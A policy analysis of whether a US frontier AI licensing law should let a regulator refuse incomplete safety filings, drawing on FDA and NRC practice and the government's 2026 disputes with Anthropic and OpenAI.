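An AI regulator would also have very few filings to learn from. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names three American companies with a clear lead (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and three others developing frontier models. If four of 20 filings are incomplete in one year, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 6 to 44 percent, and the low end is barely above the 5 percent break-even point. The real uncertainty is wider because filings from the same company tend to share faults.

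Mistakes are even harder to count. If the agency received 15 sound filings a year and had a one-in-20 chance of wrongly refusing each, it would make no false refusals in 46 percent of years, so a year without one is little evidence that staff are accurate.

Comparing developers has the same problem. Suppose one developer submits four of the 20 filings and receives two of the four refusals. Its refusal rate is 50 percent, against 12.5 percent for everyone else. If staff picked the four refusals at random, that developer would still receive two or more about one time in six, so the gap is weak evidence of bias. Checking whether the agency treats developers alike requires reading the refusal letters.

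### Sixty days for a drug, thirty for a model

The FDA's 60-day filing period is about a sixth of the year a standard new drug review takes, and twice the 30 days of government access in the June 2026 executive order. That order creates no license, but the arguments over the access period show how much delay developers will tolerate.

EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives objected that the 90 days in the draft would slow product releases. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some wanted only 14 days. The commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* argues that 90 days is "more than an entire product cycle." If so, a wrongful refusal that took 60 days to correct would take up more than two-thirds of a model's time as the developer's latest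 product. The developer might abandon the filing and wait for its next model.

A ten-day check would take a third of a 30-day window, and ten days is a significant amount of time in this industry. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request, and Center for American Progress cites a report that the administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, twelve days later. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published its framework in mid-October, so outsiders can't tell whether officials use any of the 30 days to check documents.

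The agency could save time by checking most of the file before the model is finished. A developer could send its argument, safeguard descriptions and early test reports weeks ahead. Staff would then have only the final version and the comparison tests left to check. Testing can also be fast when the testers have everything ready. SecureBio had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, and ran knowledge tests and longer practical tasks.

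### What to record

A regulator could replace the invented figures with real ones if it kept the right records from the first filing.

| To estimate | Record |
|---|---|
| Cost of a check | Staff hours for each first check and recheck |
| Cost of a full review | Hours expected at acceptance, and hours actually spent |
| Work wasted on incomplete files | When reviewers found each gap, and what they had to redo |
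| Rightful refusals | The missing item, and whether the developer supplied it |
| False refusals | Refusals reversed on appeal, or followed by acceptance with nothing important added |
| False acceptances | Checklist gaps that reviewers found later |
| Delay | Dates of first filing, notice, refusal, resubmission and final decision |
| Deterrence | Gaps found during the trial period, and questions from developers before filing |

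The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already records something like the second row. The NRC says its staff estimate the review hours before an application arrives, then adjust the estimate at the end of the acceptance review.

Recording every date matters because averages can mislead. The FDA reported in 2025 that companies took an average of 426 days to resubmit a refused application for a drug with a new active ingredient. That average leaves out companies that never resubmitted, and a few very slow cases can raise it. An AI regulator that receives 20 filings a year could publish the dates for every case.

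False refusals and false acceptances are the hardest entries to fill in, because someone has to decide which refusals were wrong. Appeals will reveal some mistakes, but a developer in a hurry may add an unnecessary document instead of appealing. The agency could have a second screener check every file independently. At 20 staff-days per file, that would take another 400 staff-days a year, a third of the net saving in the example. Checking only the refused files would take 80 staff-days, but it would miss the gaps in files that staff had wrongly accepted.

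## Would a completeness stage strengthen or politicize frontier AI licensing?

Good records help an agency catch honest mistakes, but they won't stop an official who sets out to block or help a company. In 2026 the US government restricted models from two leading AI developers without any licensing law. Those disputes hint at how officials might use a filing stage if Congress created one.

### The argument over an FDA for AI

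In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering a process in which developers would release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Tech Policy Press writes that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, reportedly tamped down his comments inside the administration.

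Even a voluntary process met resistance. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the president on the morning of the planned signing in May. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could harden into licensing.

Some opponents object to licensing as such. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the think tank AEI, Lyons (2026) argues that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects companies to gain influence over the regulator and officials to punish companies they dislike.

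But Londoño also thinks the informal system that emerged in June is worse than a formal license. He reasons that a law would require officials to publish their reasons and hear appeals. That overstates the openness of the FDA's filing stage, where the agency generally can't disclose that it has refused to file an application for an unapproved drug. An AI licensing law would provide those protections only if Congress wrote them in.

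Many people on both sides agree that unwritten rules are the worst option. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a critic of the June executive order, objects that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed." When the government restricted Anthropic's models, the company said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The two sides disagree mostly about whether officials would follow written rules.

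### The case that it would strengthen licensing

The case for a separate completeness stage has four premises: expert reviewers are scarce, gaps take less work to fix when developers hear about them early, a public list shows developers what to file, and a strict completeness requirement helps officials resist pressure to approve an incomplete file.

Reviewers are probably scarce. Frontier models already go to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for testing before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein call it an open question whether CAISI could review every model that might arrive in a 90-day window, since developers recently released six in three months. But a completeness check also takes technical staff, as the FDA's experience with drugs suggests. With only about 20 filings a year, the check could save little time, and perhaps none if reviewers can reuse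 most of their work on an incomplete file.

The evidence on early repair is better for devices than for drugs. Companies fixed most of the refused device submissions, but nobody knows whether refusing drug submissions saves time overall. In both cases, the company benefits from learning early what is missing, and a regulator can tell it that without refusing the submission.

The evidence is strongest for the public list, because the fall in generic drug refusals is best explained by companies learning under clearer rules. AI developers have no such list, since the White House finalized its testing framework in August without publishing the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An agency could publish a list without the power to refuse applications, though the threat of refusal probably made generic drug companies read their list more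 carefully.

The weakest premise in the case for a completeness stage is that it would resist political pressure. An official who would give in to White House pressure to approve a model would probably also give in to pressure to accept its safety case as complete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted Oklo's reactor application despite known gaps, and nothing in the public account suggests that anyone had to pressure it. A checklist can still make favoritism easier to see, because a reporter can point to a missing cyberattack report more easily than to a weak argument. This works only if the agency publishes the completed checklist.

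### The case that it would politicize licensing

The opposing case is that a completeness stage would politicize licensing. An official can refuse a file with very little reasoning. Courts rarely step in, and the delay hurts the developer even if someone later reverses the decision. There are few applicants, and politicians know all of them. Experts disagree about what a safety case should contain, so an official can nearly always say something is missing.

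None of the government's conflicts with AI developers in 2026 involved a completeness review, but they allow a partial test of these claims.

| Date | Government action | Legal basis | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | Two federal statutes | A judge ruled against one designation in August; an appeals court upheld the other in September |
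| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls; the order is unpublished | The government lifted the controls on June 30 |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to customers cleared by the government | None; officials asked | Officials allowed a broad launch by July 8 |

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes," but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic sued after the Pentagon called it a supply chain risk.

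Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model. Government lawyers had argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like physical hardware.

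A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute, 2–1. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a trade association article critical of the ruling, the majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved national security, and held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any hostile intent. Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering only deliberate subversion. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to.

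These rulings came 177 and 206 days after the designation, although Lin had temporarily blocked the measures earlier in the case. An administration with two legal routes can also lose on one and continue on the other. After Lin's final ruling, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk," according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

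The June order shows how little explanation a restriction can require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government published neither the order nor its reasons or legal basis. The article says the Commerce Department probably used its power to "inform" a company privately that it needs an export license. Commerce has regularly used this power for chip exports to China, but never this broadly. Some people suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, and the article notes that Commerce could have ended the speculation by explaining the order.

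Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that it had to suspend both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, which is a long time for a product that Anthropic may replace within three months.

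The order may still have been justified. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified without published reasons.

OpenAI's experience is evidence against the simplest account, that officials only punish a company they dislike. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the request about GPT-5.6 the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Officials held up the model, citing security, even though OpenAI had signed its own Pentagon deal hours after the government moved against Anthropic. But the process was just as informal. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most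 powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received feedback. Critics told them that a system without published criteria or appeals gives the government unchecked power over who can enter the market.

Each case has more influence because there are so few developers. Belfield argues that international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies. In a group that small, punishing one company can change how all the others behave. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic. But prominence also protects developers, because the public notices when a famous model disappears, whereas most refused drug applications stay secret.

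The government did all this without a filing stage, so leaving one out of a licensing law would not prevent retaliation. Another Just Security article predicted that courts would immediately block any permitting process without a basis in statute, but officials got much the same result through export controls and a request. To prevent retaliation, a licensing law would have to close those routes too, as the FRONTIER Act would for imminent catastrophic risks.

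A completeness stage would give officials a less visible way to block a model for political reasons. An export ban on a popular model makes headlines, but a letter calling item 4 inadequate looks like paperwork. Most of the harm would come from officials' discretion to decide what is "inadequate," as it did in the FDA's refusal of Moderna's flu vaccine.

Which argument is right depends on how the stage is designed. The benefits come mainly from the public list and early notice, and a law can include both while limiting discretion and delay, the main sources of political danger.

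### Favored companies and incumbents

Officials could also use the completeness stage to help a company. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back a competitor's. At the filing stage, staff could similarly favor a company by waiving a required item or letting the deadline pass on a nearly empty file.

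A favor at the filing stage would be harder to catch than an unfair refusal, because the applicant has no reason to complain and competitors can't see the file. The agency should publish its completed checklist for every application, including any items it waived. Reviewers should also be able to stop work if they find a listed item missing, as the Environmental Protection Agency can with pesticide applications. Favors at this stage do limited harm as long as the model can't go on sale until it passes substantive review.

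An incumbent can gain more by shaping the list. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for scoring jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The scores would reflect how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. An agency with no standard of its own would have good reason to borrow this one, but the companies that wrote it would also be applicants, and smaller competitors might have had no say.

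A checklist can favor large companies even if officials act in good faith. If officials modeled it on the longest existing risk reports, companies with the staff to write such reports would pass more easily. An agency can reduce this advantage by asking for evidence instead of a particular format, inviting public comment on each item, and testing the draft checklist on submissions from smaller developers. But these steps take months, and large companies usually send the most comments.

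### Safeguards and their costs

A closed public list does the most to limit officials' discretion, because it turns a dispute about safety into a question about what is in the file. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon on national security, but a judge can check whether a file contains an outside tester's report without making a national security judgment. That advantage disappears if an item depends on a secret standard, such as the classified benchmark under the June order. A closed list also means that officials must accept a file that omits a danger they didn't foresee, and leave the problem to reviewers.

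Requiring a career official to make the completeness decision would make it harder for a political appointee to intervene quietly, as Vinay Prasad reportedly did when he overruled FDA staff on Moderna's application. The protection would be limited, because the agency's leaders could reassign the official. Voters also couldn't hold the official responsible for a bad decision. A reasonable compromise is to let the head of the agency overrule the official, but only in a signed, published memo.

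Giving written reasons takes an agency very little effort. In its letter, the agency should name the missing item on the list and specify exactly what the developer could send to supply it. An official acting in bad faith can invent a reason, but then has to defend it. In July, Lin said that the record in Anthropic's case had "gotten worse for the government" over time, according to Michigan Public, and a month later she ruled against the government.

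Publishing refusals promptly would let outsiders compare how officials treat different developers, which matters because 20 filings a year are too few for statistics to reveal much. But it could expose an unannounced model, trade secrets or a weakness that attackers could use, so the agency would need to redact some details. An official could also use the publicity to make an example of a company. Publishing acceptances in the same format would make a refusal stand out less.

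If developers get one chance to fix a gap before refusal, a missing signature won't delay them by weeks. This would add a few days to some cases, and a few developers would file before they were ready, counting on the chance to fix gaps later. Officials could abuse the process by raising a new gap each time a developer responds. California's rule for building permits prevents this by barring a city from adding to its first list of missing items.

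Filing over protest gives the developer the most protection, because the developer can do it without anyone else agreeing that the refusal was wrong. The FDA makes protest slow and unattractive. An AI agency could instead start the review clock on the day the developer protests, assign different reviewers and otherwise treat the file normally. Reviewers would get a few hopeless files, but they could deny those early. An official who wants to block the model could still try on the merits, but would have to give reasons a court could review.

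A quick appeal matters less if the developer can protest, but it still helps when a wrongful refusal damages a company's reputation or when officials keep misreading the same item. A panel that ruled within ten days would be far faster than the courts were in Anthropic's case. The agency would need to keep qualified people available for perhaps one dispute a year, though it could borrow them from elsewhere in government. If Congress would accept only one of these two protections, protest is the better choice.

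The law may require some of these safeguards. If courts treat a model's software or outputs as speech protected by the First Amendment, a licensing system will probably need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government will have to justify any denial.

### When the agency misses its deadline

A default for missed deadlines limits how long officials can block a company by doing nothing. For example, if officials miss the deadline for checking a file, it could count as complete and go to reviewers. This does little harm under a licensing law, because the developer still can't release the model without a license. A closed list would stop officials from avoiding the default with a trivial objection.

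The alternative, automatic permission to release the model, is much riskier. An official who favored a company could let its model through without signing an approval, just by leaving the file unopened. An administration that opposed licensing could cut the agency's staff until every model went through by default. A similar default in the Clean Water Act led states and companies to manipulate the date when the review period began.

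Even after automatic acceptance, a developer could wait indefinitely for reviewers to finish. A law could let the developer ask a court to order a decision within, say, 15 days, but not let the court approve the model itself. A shield like the one for air permits could protect models already on sale, unless officials made a separate finding of danger.

Deadlines also need to cover the steps around the review. The June order sets no firm deadline for officials to decide whether a model is covered. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release usually follows a period of access for trusted partners, so the delay can exceed the order's 30 days. A ten-day limit on the completeness check would not help much if officials could wait a month before agreeing that the developer had filed.

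### Alternatives to a separate stage

The simplest alternative is to let substantive review begin when the file arrives. Within ten days, reviewers would publish a list of any missing items, and the review clock would pause only while the developer supplied them. This would remove the power to refuse incomplete files, which officials could misuse. But experts would spend some time on unfinished files. Officials could also abuse the power to pause the clock, so the law should limit how often they can use it.

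Rolling submission, in which developers send finished chapters before the model is ready, would spread out the reviewers' work. But it would be hard to tell when the file is complete, and reviewers may spend time on chapters that the developer later rewrites. The law would still need to specify a last item, such as tests of the final version, that starts the official review period.

Meetings before filing would help developers whose arguments don't fit a template. Some of this contact already exists. In June, Anthropic offered government evaluators earlier access to its models and safeguards, with its own staff working alongside them. But informal advice gives developers little protection. Londoño recounts Anthropic's claim that officials had tested Fable 5 and assured the company it was safe before the government restricted it. Both sides should sign minutes of each meeting, and the agency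 should publish a summary after its decision so that other developers get the same guidance. Agency staff will be more cautious if what they say can bind the agency, which may make the meetings less useful.

Outside certification would take the completeness decision away from government officials. A private assessor would confirm that every item was in the file, and the agency would then go straight to substantive review. Illinois's audits have a weakness in that developers pay for them directly, which the agency could avoid by assigning assessors and charging developers a fee. If the government licenses the assessors, an administration could still pressure them by threatening the license of one that helped a company it disliked.

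A state or country could also skip approval and require developers to publish their evidence for officials to check. California has taken this approach, which *Trust but Verify* describes. Officials would then have no approval power to misuse, but also no routine way to stop a dangerous release.

If Congress requires approval, a new agency with five to ten applicants should probably start without the power to refuse incomplete safety cases. It could publish its list of required contents, hold recorded meetings and announce any gaps within ten days of filing. If developers were still sending incomplete safety cases after about two years, Congress would have evidence that the agency needed the power to refuse them, and could grant it along with a right to protest refusals.
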